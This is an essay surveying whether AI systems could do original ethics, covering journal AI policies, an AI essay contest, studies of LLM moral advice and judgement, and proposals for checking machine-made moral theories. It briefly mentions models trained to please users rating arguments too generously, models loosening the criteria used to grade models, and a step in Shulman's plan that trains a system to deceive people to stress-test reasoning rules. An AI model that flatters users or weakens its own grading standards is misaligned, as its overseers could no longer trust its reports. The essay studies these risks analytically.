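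Svensson replies that philosophers wrote clumsily long before AI, and that few of them could honestly claim to have had a completely new idea. Much of their work interprets, analyses and surveys what others have said. This description of the profession seems right, and it would be unfair to hold Claude to a standard that most published philosophers don't meet. But Goldstein's article can't show whether Claude is capable of originality, because Goldstein deserves the credit or blame for how original its thesis is.

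Goldstein said his goal was "to discover new, important truths" and that using AI well helps people discover more of them. One article is not much evidence for that claim, though he may be right. Two months after Goldstein's post, Strohmaier knew of no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem, so he either hadn't heard of the article or didn't count it.

### Why the journal then banned AI-written work

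On 24 August, eleven days after Goldstein's post, Daily Nous reported that the journal would no longer accept AI-authored content. *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the reasons, which Seth Lazar, an associate editor, had shared online. Journals spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. People have many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to show talent. If Claude can write most of an article, publishing it reveals much less about the person who submitted it.

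None of this counts against the article itself. Someone could support the ban and still think machine-written ethics is as good as any other kind. *Publishing Robots* treats helping universities choose whom to hire as a side effect, but the journal has effectively decided that this is one of its main purposes.

The weakest claim in the argument is that knowledge has plenty of other outlets. Anyone can put a paper online, but getting people to read it is much harder. Noichl found signs that AI-generated content is increasingly clogging the preprint servers where philosophers post papers before publication. A brilliant machine-written theory of what people owe to future generations could easily go unread there among hundreds of bad ones. Journals help readers by choosing which papers to publish, which is also why Schwitzgebel thinks a Daily Nous reader should care whether an expert wrote a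 paper. If every good journal bans machine-written work, someone else will have to pick out the machine-written papers worth reading.

A supporter of AI could also ask which talent the journal wants to certify. Lazar's statement defines talented researchers as people who can do the work alone or with other researchers, so skill at directing Claude presumably doesn't count. This rule is sensible while philosophers do most of their own thinking. If they come to do most of their work by directing models, the journal will be certifying a skill that matters less to that work.

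The ban also depends on honesty, so it first stops people like Goldstein, who told the journal what he had done. Others don't tell. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) reports Noichl's warning that his estimate of 12% depends on the choice of detector and on how many false alarms are allowed. Suppose a detector catches all machine-written text and flags 12% of everything it checks. If it wrongly flags 1% of human text, about 11% of the total is machine-written. If it wrongly flags 5%, only about 7% is. Either way, philosophers publish far more machine-written text than they admit to, and some of them are presumably getting the credit that the ban is meant to protect.

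#### The reasons other journals give

*Ethics* had already announced in December 2025 that it would not consider work by an AI author, because AI tools can't take responsibility. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* adds that authors must disclose which tools they used and how, and that the journal considers it plagiarism to present a model's sentences, or even its list of objections, as one's own.

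The plagiarism rule is about people who take credit for a machine's work, so it doesn't apply to a theory that no person claims to have written. The responsibility rule does apply to such a theory, but a human sponsor of the kind that *Publishing Robots* proposes could satisfy the rule.

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* gives a deeper reason. Its *BJPS AI Policy* (2026), which the British Society for the Philosophy of Science published in October, treats philosophy as something done "by persons, for persons" and says it aims to cultivate understanding, not merely to generate truths. This reason would still apply however much the machines improved, because a better machine wouldn't obviously be a person. It is also the reason most open to dispute, as Loi would point out, though the journal is open about taking a side. The editors admit that philosophers haven't reached a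 consensus and that the journal may change its policy when they do. Until then, the editors think it's safer to be too strict than too permissive.

Lazar seems to have some sympathy with this view. In October he launched an Oxford series on the philosophy of AI and computing. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, quotes his announcement that the series treats philosophical progress as more than accumulating true claims. Lazar also wrote that AI systems can now produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper on the first attempt, which is one reason he wants philosophers to meet in person.

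Editors may soon try to agree on a common approach. Weinberg reports that the Marc Sanders Foundation, which funds philosophy prizes, is paying for a conference at New York University in April 2027. The confirmed guests include the editors of *Ethics*, *Mind* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*.

### A contest for machine-written essays

Because journals have mixed motives, a contest might be a better test of what the models can do. Thornley and Goodsell, of the National University of Singapore, launched one in September 2026. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, the aim is to gauge AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community".

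Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* allowed each entrant to submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. An AI had to generate most of each essay, though people could guide it, and each entry needed a report on how the essay was produced. The top three prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entries with creative methods. Forethought Research is funding all the awards. Entries closed on 31 October, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

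The reports on method may be more useful than the ranking. If a winning essay's human author supplied the thesis and rewrote the introduction, we would learn roughly what we learned from Goldstein's article. A winning essay from someone who only typed "write something original about ethics" would be much more surprising. Clips, the agent that emailed Weinberg, had an essay of about 2,300 words ready to enter. An essay by such an agent could be closer to full automation than anything Goldstein did, since it might have a thesis that no philosopher chose. To judge that, readers would need to know what instructions the agent's owner had given it.

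The judges include David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, and Hilary Greaves, known for hers on what people owe to the far future. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls them a good panel but notes a skew towards fairly technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. Within ethics, Greaves, Jake Nebel and Christian Tarsney have all worked on how to compare populations of different sizes, which involves a lot of mathematics, so an entry on average utilitarianism would find expert readers, perhaps more than an entry on forgiveness would.

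The contest also has no human competitors, so first prize will show only that an essay was the best of the machine-written entries, which might all be weak. If the judges publish comments, those could give a better idea of how the essays compare with human work.

A one-time prize in the philosophy of mind for 2027, described in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg 2026), has a better design for that purpose. Authors may use AI but must remove anything that would reveal who they are, whether a model helped them, or which model it was. This is output-only evaluation in practice, since the judges will read human and machine-assisted essays together without knowing which are which. Authors decide for themselves whether to report a paper as human-only, so some labels may be wrong. It would be good to try the same thing in ethics.

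### What expert readers made of earlier models

Philosophers tried a blind test when the models were much weaker. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser took GPT-3, a model from 2020, and trained it further on the writings of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as free will and whether a robot could have beliefs, then collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. Readers had to say which of the five answers was Dennett's.

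Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. Experts on Dennett's work were right about 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected at least 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did barely better than chance.

This was startling at the time, but it mainly showed that a model could sound like Dennett for a paragraph or so. The model had a lifetime of his opinions to copy, and how much an answer sounds like him doesn't determine whether it is true. Automated ethics would have to go beyond what any philosopher has already said, and nobody can test that by asking whether readers mistake the result for a particular philosopher's work.

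In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, Weinberg (2026) reports on the three-year interview study in which one participant called AI a "mirror". Its 16 participants, all philosophy scholars, assessed answers without knowing their source and rated AI's philosophical abilities. As the models improved, the participants gave AI more credit for formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking.

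A cynical explanation is that they raised their standard whenever a machine came close to meeting it. Another is that people often discover what they value in a skill only when they meet someone who has the rest of it. A music teacher might think she wants pupils who play the right notes at the right speed, until she hears a machine do it. Both explanations could be right, and sixteen people are too few to tell. One way to find out would be to ask philosophers to write down in advance what a machine would have to do, and then hold them to it.

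### What the public made of GPT-4o's moral advice

Ordinary readers are easier to please. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues took 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. GPT-4o answered the same letters. Then 900 Americans rated the advice on how moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct it was. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher than Appiah's on all four.

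Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had found something similar in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They gave 299 American adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without saying which was which, and the participants rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written some of the evaluations, participants could tell which ones more often than chance. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's evaluations because they were better than the ones people wrote.

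These results show that a language model can give moral advice that people find at least as sensible as a professional's. If ethics is for guiding action, this is valuable, because people are more likely to follow advice they think is good. A model is also faster, since Appiah can answer only a few of his readers' letters a week and GPT-4o could answer all of them in a morning.

The results show much less about whether the advice was right. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriages between Black and white people. Raters then would probably have given a machine low marks for correctness if it had told an interracial couple to marry against their parents' wishes, and high marks if it had told them to separate. The raters in 2025 may have been wiser, but if they share some moral mistake, advice that reflects it will look better to them than advice that doesn't.

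They also rated the advice one letter at a time. That is fair for an advice column, but it is a poor test of a moral theory, which has to give consistent answers across cases. An adviser could tell one reader that she must never lie to her husband and tell the next that a kind lie does no harm, and both replies could seem thoughtful to anyone who didn't read them together. Style may also have affected the ratings. A newspaper columnist has to entertain other readers as well as answer the letter-writer, while a chatbot can simply be patient and reassuring, and raters might mistake that warmth for wisdom.

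The comparison with Appiah is a little misleading. He is an expert in moral philosophy, but the study compared two sets of letters rather than GPT-4o's moral philosophy with his.

### Models as judges of arguments

A system that did ethics alone would have to judge arguments as well as write them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranks language models by how well they judge philosophical arguments. There was some reason to expect that better models wouldn't be better judges. Developers train models partly to please their users, which could make them rate bad arguments too highly. Safety training could also make them less likely to question widely accepted ideas, which moral philosophers have to do.

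The models mostly ranked as their general abilities would suggest. Newer models typically did better than older ones from the same company (GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, for example), and larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Showing a model a few worked examples first made it reason more thoroughly, but this prevented only some mistakes.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that models' philosophical judgement will improve along with their other abilities, and current models are considerably stronger than those in the ranking. But a ranking shows only which model is best, and the best might still be a mediocre judge. The test also measures agreement with the ratings in the dataset, so it has the same drawback as testing GenEth by its agreement with ethicists.

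### Chambers's test

The bioethicist Tod Chambers proposed a harder test in the Hastings Center essay *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* (2026). To count as a scholar, a machine would have to produce something new and have May's "corrective vision", the ability to see what needs correcting.

Chambers needs novelty that is worth having, because novelty alone is too easy to achieve. Probably nobody has ever claimed that it is wrong to whistle within forty miles of a lighthouse, and a machine could produce a million claims like it in an afternoon. Somebody has to judge which new claims are worth having, but people already do this when they referee papers, and they could referee a machine's papers in the same way.

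Corrective vision is harder to test. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher published a short article describing 22 medical studies he considered unethical. In one of them, doctors had injected live cancer cells into hospital patients who knew only that they would receive "some cells". Most of his examples had already appeared in respectable medical journals, where readers had passed over them. He didn't need a new moral theory, since almost anyone who thought about the cancer cells for a minute would have agreed with him.

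A language model could have read far more of those journals than Beecher did and, if asked, would have very quickly found studies in which patients hadn't properly consented. But Beecher's achievement was largely to see that the question was worth asking. A model trained on the medical writing of the time, in which hardly anyone objected to such studies, might have summarised the one about cancer cells without mentioning consent.

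Researchers could try this by training a model only on text from before 1966, asking it to summarise the studies that Beecher criticised, and seeing whether it objected to any of them without being asked. The training text would include the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which requires the consent of experimental subjects, but Beecher had access to the Code too.

Claude's attempt at Chambers's test appears beneath the essay. Such an attempt is better evidence about novelty than about corrective vision, because the test includes the hint that something needs correcting. That is still a much smaller hint than Goldstein gave Claude by supplying the thesis.

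A stricter version wouldn't mention ethics. Someone could give Claude a month of dull work, such as summarising hospital policies, and count the moral problems it raised unprompted that doctors and patients later agreed were real. They would also have to count false alarms, because a model could catch every bad policy by objecting to all of them.

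## How a machine's ethical theory could be checked

One way to check a machine against human judgment is to count the moral problems it finds that doctors and patients later agree were real. This works while the machine only finds problems that people have missed. If it produced a new ethical theory that contradicted what people think, they would need another way to tell whether the theory was right.

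Mathematicians can filter machine-written papers by checking the proofs. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in a comment at Daily Nous that someone at OpenAI had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers with AI in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, and only about ten were worth reading. Checking proofs can therefore rule out most of the papers before anyone has to judge which are interesting. Checking the logic of a thousand machine-written theories of what people owe to future generations would rule out far fewer, because many false moral theories contain no logical errors.

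Forecasts can be checked against what happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026) compared the probabilities that three older language models gave for 568 events with the actual outcomes. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an error score of 0.25. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, and the combined predictions of human forecasters scored 0.08. Scoring a theory about discounting this way would require knowing whether a death in 2526 matters as much as a death today.

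Some philosophical claims can be checked. Matthew Braham pointed out at Daily Nous that philosophers can show that a position collapses into the one it was meant to avoid, or that two principles aren't equivalent. A machine's theory should be tested in all these ways, but several incompatible theories may pass every test.

This problem is worst for people who care only about truth, because they gain little from a set of theories that contains the true one if they can't tell which it is. Someone who values moral reasoning for its own sake may still get something out of working on a false theory.

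### Marking the reasoning

A machine's moral reasoning can be assessed even when its conclusion can't be. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria for judging how well a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to force oneself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and another model checks which criteria a response meets.

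Chiu and colleagues also had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, too close to tell apart. This was the result they wanted, because they think such dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. But if only one of two opposite conclusions is true, scoring the reasoning won't show which one it is.

### A ladder of graders

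Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade the first machines on how well they reason. Each generation of machines would then grade the next. The graders would try not to reward agreement with their own views, but they could mark a machine down for an absurd conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat.

This works only if a grader can recognise philosophy that is better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good than to match it. A reader at Forethought, which published the essay, replied that this is not at all obvious. Philosophy may differ from cooking, where people who can't make good soup can still recognise it. Parfit's quality is easy to see now partly because other philosophers have spent decades testing his arguments. David Hume said that his *Treatise of Human Nature* "fell dead-born from the press",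 though it is now among the most admired books in philosophy.

Machines have a related problem when they grade each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. The judges overrated weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated stronger models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. A grader on the ladder would read the reasoning and might recognise that the other machine was right, so the effect should be smaller. But a better machine could still lose marks where it had improved.

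Models have already started to correct the criteria philosophers wrote for grading moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the *MoReBench* criteria against the benchmark's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. Another model reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

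Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about ethics better than *MoReBench* suggested. They may be right, since many of the original criteria demanded several things at once. But here models loosened the criteria used to grade models, and the scores rose. On a ladder, it would be hard to tell whether the graders had corrected the standard or lowered it.

The new criteria also make it harder to choose the next grader, which requires a test that only the best machines pass. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, while the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2.

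Small losses would add up too. Suppose each round of grading has a 95% chance of preserving whatever made the philosophers' standard good. After ten rounds, the chance it has survived is about 60%.

Even perfect skill at philosophy might not lead to one theory. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, but hopes that enough skill would settle the matter, just as people with enough skill in biology can see that evolution is true. However, biologists could also check evolution against physical evidence such as fossils, which has no obvious equivalent in ethics.

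### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman's plan doesn't require anyone to grade philosophy. He described it in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The idea is to find the ways of reasoning that work best on questions with knowable answers and then use them on moral questions. It goes roughly like this:

1. People write down rules of reasoning, such as "ask whether you would accept this argument if it favoured the other side".
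2. AI systems answer questions by following different sets of rules, and other systems check that they do.
3. Researchers score each set of rules on questions with knowable answers.
4. They choose a set that does well and is short, so that nobody can hide the answers they want inside it.
5. They train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
6. They put moral questions to systems that follow those rules.

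Changing the rules for publishing research can make it much more reliable. Shulman says that only about half the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other scientists repeat them, partly because researchers decide how to present their data after seeing it. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. According to Shulman, these studies' findings hold up about as well as they should.

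A harder test would be to predict quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900. Shulman concedes that there are few tests like this, because history has happened only once and its large events are connected. For example, a system that has learned the right answer about quantum mechanics has also had a hint about nuclear weapons.

The plan's weakest point is that moral premises don't affect the scores. Suppose two systems use the same rules and factual assumptions, but one gives a death the same weight whenever it occurs and the other discounts deaths at 1% a year. They will make the same predictions about elections and epidemics, so testing those predictions can't favour either system. Bentham's Bulldog calls the plan arguably the most promising one, but accepts that a system might also need the right starting intuitions.

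It's also unclear how closely moral reasoning correlates with other abilities. In *MoReBench*, models' scores had almost no correlation with their scores in mathematics, coding or general reasoning. This would count against Shulman's plan, except that the wording of the criteria had a large effect on the scores. The dataset of rated philosophical arguments gives his plan more support, since more capable models were mostly better at judging those arguments.

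Another reader at Forethought suggested also asking whether a system's philosophical rules seem plausible in themselves. This is sensible, but it requires someone to judge plausibility, and the plan was attractive because it seemed to avoid such judgments.

### Agreement between separately built systems

If systems built by different people all reached the same moral theory, that would seem to be good evidence for it. Shulman compares this to geology, where scientists whose religions have incompatible creation stories still agree about when the dinosaurs lived.

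Agreement among systems is stronger evidence if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose ten systems independently answer a yes-or-no moral question, each is right 70% of the time, and yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. If yes is right, the chance that all ten say yes is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. If no is right, the chance is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. So if all ten say yes, the odds that yes is right are about 4,800 to 1.

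If the systems share all their errors, the other nine add no evidence, so the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for one system.

The first figure no longer holds if there is even a small chance that all ten systems got their answer from the same source. The table shows the effect of such a chance, assuming the systems are otherwise independent.

| Chance that all ten share one answer | Odds that a unanimous answer is right |
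|---|---|
| 0% | About 4,800 to 1 |
| 1% | About 12 to 1 |
| 10% | About 3.2 to 1 |
| 100% | 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1 |

Ten independent systems will almost never all be wrong together. So if all ten are wrong, a common source of error is by far the likeliest explanation, even if we gave it only a 1% chance beforehand.

#### How independent today's models are

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that current models learn from overlapping collections of web text, mostly by predicting the next word, and then go through similar further training.

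Different AI models make similar mistakes on questions with known answers. In Spiro's study, the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem of shared mistakes.

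Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimated how many independent forecasters a group of models is worth. If *N* models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies of the same small model were worth about 1.4, and ten models from different families would be worth about 2.2. With 2.2 systems instead of ten, the odds of 4,800 to 1 in the example would fall to roughly 6 to 1.

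Much of the similarity seems to come from training models towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions were about popular misconceptions, so models trained on the same text would probably share mistakes. They may also share mistakes on moral questions for the same reason.

#### How similar their moral judgements are

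Ethics has no answer key, so researchers can measure how often models agree but not how often they are wrong together. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues gave 500 short moral cases to people and to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On average, two models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, and two people did so 88% of the time.

The models' reasons were much more alike than people's. When judging everyday actions, both groups could choose their reasons from ten principles, including avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing gratitude. On a scale where 1 means choosing exactly the same principles, the average overlap was 0.69 between models and 0.42 between people. Asking a second model is therefore less likely to add a new consideration than asking a second person.

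In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested models from five companies on 100 moral scenarios. The models were unanimous on 79. On the other 21, they agreed about as often as chance would predict, partly because Madur selected those scenarios for the models' disagreement. Philosophers also dispute most of those 21 cases, so the models mostly agreed on cases where people didn't need their help.

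Other researchers use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) found that ten models from nine companies all gave the least weight to sanctity, and eight gave the most to authority. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) also found that models from different companies had very similar priorities, but those models mostly chose care and fairness. The later study used newer models, but the difference may also come from how the researchers asked their questions. If so, a priority that every model shares might be mostly a result of the test, which would make it weak evidence about morality.

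Some evidence points the other way. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models rely on different moral foundations, and that the differences grow as models become more capable. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models' answers broadly converged but were not identical. If Kirgis is right, future models will agree less often, and their agreement will mean more.

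For now, disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement. If two models trained on similar text disagree about discounting, at least one has probably made a mistake, and people can look for it. Developers could make agreement more informative by training models on texts from traditions that had little contact with each other. But people wrote all those texts, so Street's worry about the evolution of human intuitions would apply to every model.

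### When a theory contradicts a firm intuition

Suppose a machine's theory has passed all these checks, and it implies that a surgeon may secretly kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Nearly everyone finds this monstrous. Should they give up the theory or the intuition?

The theory itself rests on other intuitions, such as that five deaths are worse than one. People would therefore have to decide which intuitions to trust, and they might reasonably be surer that the surgeon shouldn't kill the patient than of anything in the argument for doing so. But people have been just as sure of things that turned out to be wrong.

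In about 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law shouldn't punish sex between men, which most people found revolting and English law then punished with death. Bentham worked through the harms it was supposed to do, such as reducing the population, and argued that it did none of them. His theory led him to the right conclusion, even though it contradicted most people's intuition. He never published the essay, which first appeared in 1978.

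Intuition has also been right where a theory was wrong. In the seventeenth century, some followers of Descartes believed that animals were machines without feelings. They reportedly cut open live dogs and dismissed the cries as noise, when the ordinary intuition that the dogs were in pain was correct.

In both cases, the side that was wrong relied on a false factual belief. Shulman gives similar examples. People defended the divine right of kings by claiming that God had given kings their authority. Others argued that women should stay out of certain professions because women didn't want to enter them, but Shulman points out that if this were true, there would seem to be no need to keep them out. So when a theory and an intuition conflict, it is worth finding out which factual claims each depends on. Machines selected under Shulman's plan should be good at this.

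The intuition about the surgeon doesn't seem to depend on a mistake of this kind. Some people might object only because they expect the killing to be discovered and frighten patients away from hospitals, but most would still object if they were certain it would stay secret. Past reforms give them little reason to change their minds.

The history of reform also makes theories look better than they are. People call a change a reform because they approve of the result, and they tend to forget the theories that shocked people and were wrong. Eugenics had many learned supporters in the early twentieth century, and it led to the forced sterilisation of tens of thousands of Americans.

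One of the readers at Forethought argues that moral progress generally comes from experience of the world rather than reflection. People could learn whether women wanted to be doctors by letting them try, and they could also try some of a machine's proposals on a small scale. Most Israeli kibbutzim, for example, used to have children sleep in houses separate from their parents. They had abandoned the practice by the end of the 1990s, largely because parents wanted their children at home. But a trial like this mainly shows what people are willing to live with, and it would be wrong to run one on the surgeon's proposal.

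Another suggestion at Forethought is to check that a machine gets the right answers in cases where people are already confident. This would catch some terrible theories. But in 1785 most people would have been confident that sex between men deserved punishment, so they would have rejected any machine that agreed with Bentham that it didn't. It would be better to let a theory fail a few of these cases and then examine which ones it failed.

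### Whether it matters who wrote the argument

Readers who can't check a conclusion directly can at least consider its source. Schwitzgebel argued on this basis in July 2026 that journals should reject AI-written papers. He describes expert authorship as evidence about evidence, because it suggests that an argument is worth reading.

Schwitzgebel says that this would hold even if the expert and the machine had written the same words. A reader who finds a gap in an expert's argument has some reason to think that she has missed something herself, whereas a gap in an unreliable machine's argument is more likely to be real. He also thinks that an expert's approval of a machine's draft can't replace authorship, partly because it is easy to accept a word that is nearly right once it is on the page.

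Some evidence suggests that machine authorship is a warning sign about a paper's quality. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute, a critic named Arandjelović said in March 2026 that a philosophy article contained invented citations, which he took as a clear sign of AI. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, Daniel Greco says that the papers he has suspected of being AI-written, as an editor and referee, have had serious problems regardless of who wrote them. Some go on for pages while saying very little. But good AI-written papers may not have made him suspicious, in which case his experience wouldn't reflect them.

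Readers at Daily Nous disagreed about how much it matters who wrote a paper once a journal has accepted it. Dale Miller thought it matters little if the journal is as good as *Ethics*. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that the author has usually thought about the subject more than any referee. Miller agreed that he would rather read a philosopher he respects than a stranger, but he wasn't sure that an unknown human's paper deserves more attention than an AI's.

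Eli Alshanetsky accepts that an expert's choice of words is valuable evidence but doubts that journals can require human authorship. Journals have no public way to verify it, so they would have to rely on pledges and editors' hunches about style. Authors who are already trusted would find it easier to get published, and anonymous review would suffer. In BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), a longtime editor of *Bioethics* also opposes such policing, even though some authors now send the journal two or three article-length manuscripts a week.

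Authorship also matters because it can give readers evidence about an idea's quality. If a philosopher spends a year on a paper, readers can infer that she thought the idea was worth a year of work. A machine can write a paper in minutes, so the fact that it wrote one is almost no evidence of whether the idea is good, and this would still be true if machines became better philosophers than people.

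In mathematics, authorship matters much less once someone has checked the proof. Braham's example at Daily Nous was the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain functions can be reversed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved it by using Claude to find a counterexample. Other mathematicians began checking the counterexample, and nobody has to trust Claude to accept it. Kris Rhodes wrote in the same discussion that word choice matters in philosophy but needn't matter in a proof that people can check formally.

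A machine could earn trust in ethics through its track record. Its developers could publish how often critics had found factual errors, invalid steps or overlooked counterexamples in its arguments, and how many drafts it had produced for each one it released. This record would help readers decide whether to read the machine's work, but it couldn't show how often its moral conclusions were true.

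## What people would lose, keep and gain

Suppose machines did ethics better than people do. They would notice more moral mistakes, build better theories and judge those theories more reliably. People who dislike this prospect worry about losing five things: the chance to discover something first, understanding, moral skill, self-government, and conversation with others.

If machines produced moral theories, how much people would lose of each activity in ethics would depend on what that activity needs. The search for an undiscovered answer would end once a machine found it, just as a treasure hunt ends when anyone finds the treasure. But people could continue any activity that only needs them to take part, even if machines did it better, just as choirs still sing although people can listen to recordings of better ones.

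| Good | Must the answer be unknown? | Must humans find it? | Must people take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding | No | No, if machines can explain it | Yes, by following the explanation |
| Moral skill | No | No | Yes, by practising |
| Self-government | No | No | Yes, by deciding what to accept |
| Conversation | Only for some conversations | No | Yes |

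### Being first

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, grew up believing that one way for a life to go well was to discover something. Discoveries are scarce because each can be made only once. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated. If machines work everything out first, every human philosopher will, like Scott, reach only what has already been found.

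Lederman has come to think that being the first to discover something matters less than it seems. If historians learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved the people he saved. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, such as understanding, a solved problem or the discoverer's own joy.

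The example works partly because the alien told no one about penicillin. If it had told everyone, Fleming would have had nobody left to save. But it would be strange to regret that on Fleming's behalf, and Lederman thinks there is something narcissistic about mourning the end of other people's suffering because you lose the chance to be a hero.

Daniel Greco's essay "Meaning deferred is meaning denied" (October 2026) argues, according to Weinberg's (2026) summary in *Mini-Heap*, that if people lose something significant when AI beats them to a discovery, that seems to imply they gained something significant too. Being beaten to a cure or a great theorem hurts largely because the discovery is worth having, and now everyone has it. Nobody minds being beaten to a trivial fact, such as the number of pebbles on a beach.

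The South Pole is an awkward case for this argument. Scott lost a great deal when Amundsen beat him there, but humanity gained very little from Amundsen's arrival, because almost all the value in a pure race lies in winning. So Greco's point is reassuring only about discoveries like penicillin, whose value lies mostly in how they benefit humanity.

As with penicillin, the benefit of a moral discovery matters more than who makes it. A philosopher who hoped nobody would notice an injustice before she had written about it would have badly misunderstood what was wrong with it. Very few people ever make a moral discovery, and whenever someone does, everyone else loses the chance to make it.

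None of this consoles Lederman, because he was trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it. He compares his grief to what people might feel about the dying dialects of Val Camonica, an Italian valley whose villages have their own words for a boiled chestnut and a dried one. Even the old people there don't want to go back fifty years, to when they couldn't be sure of a meal. People can reasonably grieve for something and still be glad, on balance, that it is gone.

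### Understanding

Lederman thinks it is good for people to understand some truths, no matter who finds them. A student who sees why average utilitarianism has absurd consequences understands this just as well even if someone else saw it first. Lederman also thinks people need to weigh the arguments and make up their own minds, even if machines come to find all the new arguments.

People could feel part of machine-led work in ethics only if the machines produced arguments that people could follow. Lederman shares the writer Douglas Hofstadter's fear that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Lederman can't follow every detail of the best human work today, but he understands enough to feel part of the effort. He wouldn't feel that way about a project he couldn't understand at all.

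Something like this has already happened in mathematics, on a small scale. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). Mathematicians compete to find elliptic curves, which are equations of a certain kind, with a high "rank", which roughly measures how plentiful their solutions are. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, they gave a geometric explanation. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations. "We didn't *learn* anything really," said Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

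An unexplained answer might leave people understanding less than they would have without it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) says he announced what he considers his best theorem at a conference, in a remark at the bottom of his last slide, and never wrote out the proof. He hoped somebody younger would do it, but he now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up.

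If a machine produced the conclusion that governments should stop discounting future deaths, but gave no reasons, ethicists who work for credit might respond the same way. Other people would have more incentive to ask for the reasons, since they would pay the resulting taxes.

### Moral skill

Ethics is partly a matter of arguing well, but much of the skill is in noticing things. If a colleague goes quiet after a joke, somebody has to notice before anyone can ask a machine what to do. People who stop using such abilities because technology does the work might lose them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling".

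The philosophers at Trinity College voted unanimously to ban AI from their courses, and Weinberg reports that the ban currently applies to them as well as their students. This shows how strongly they believe that AI undermines thinking, but it doesn't measure the effect. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured something close to that effect.

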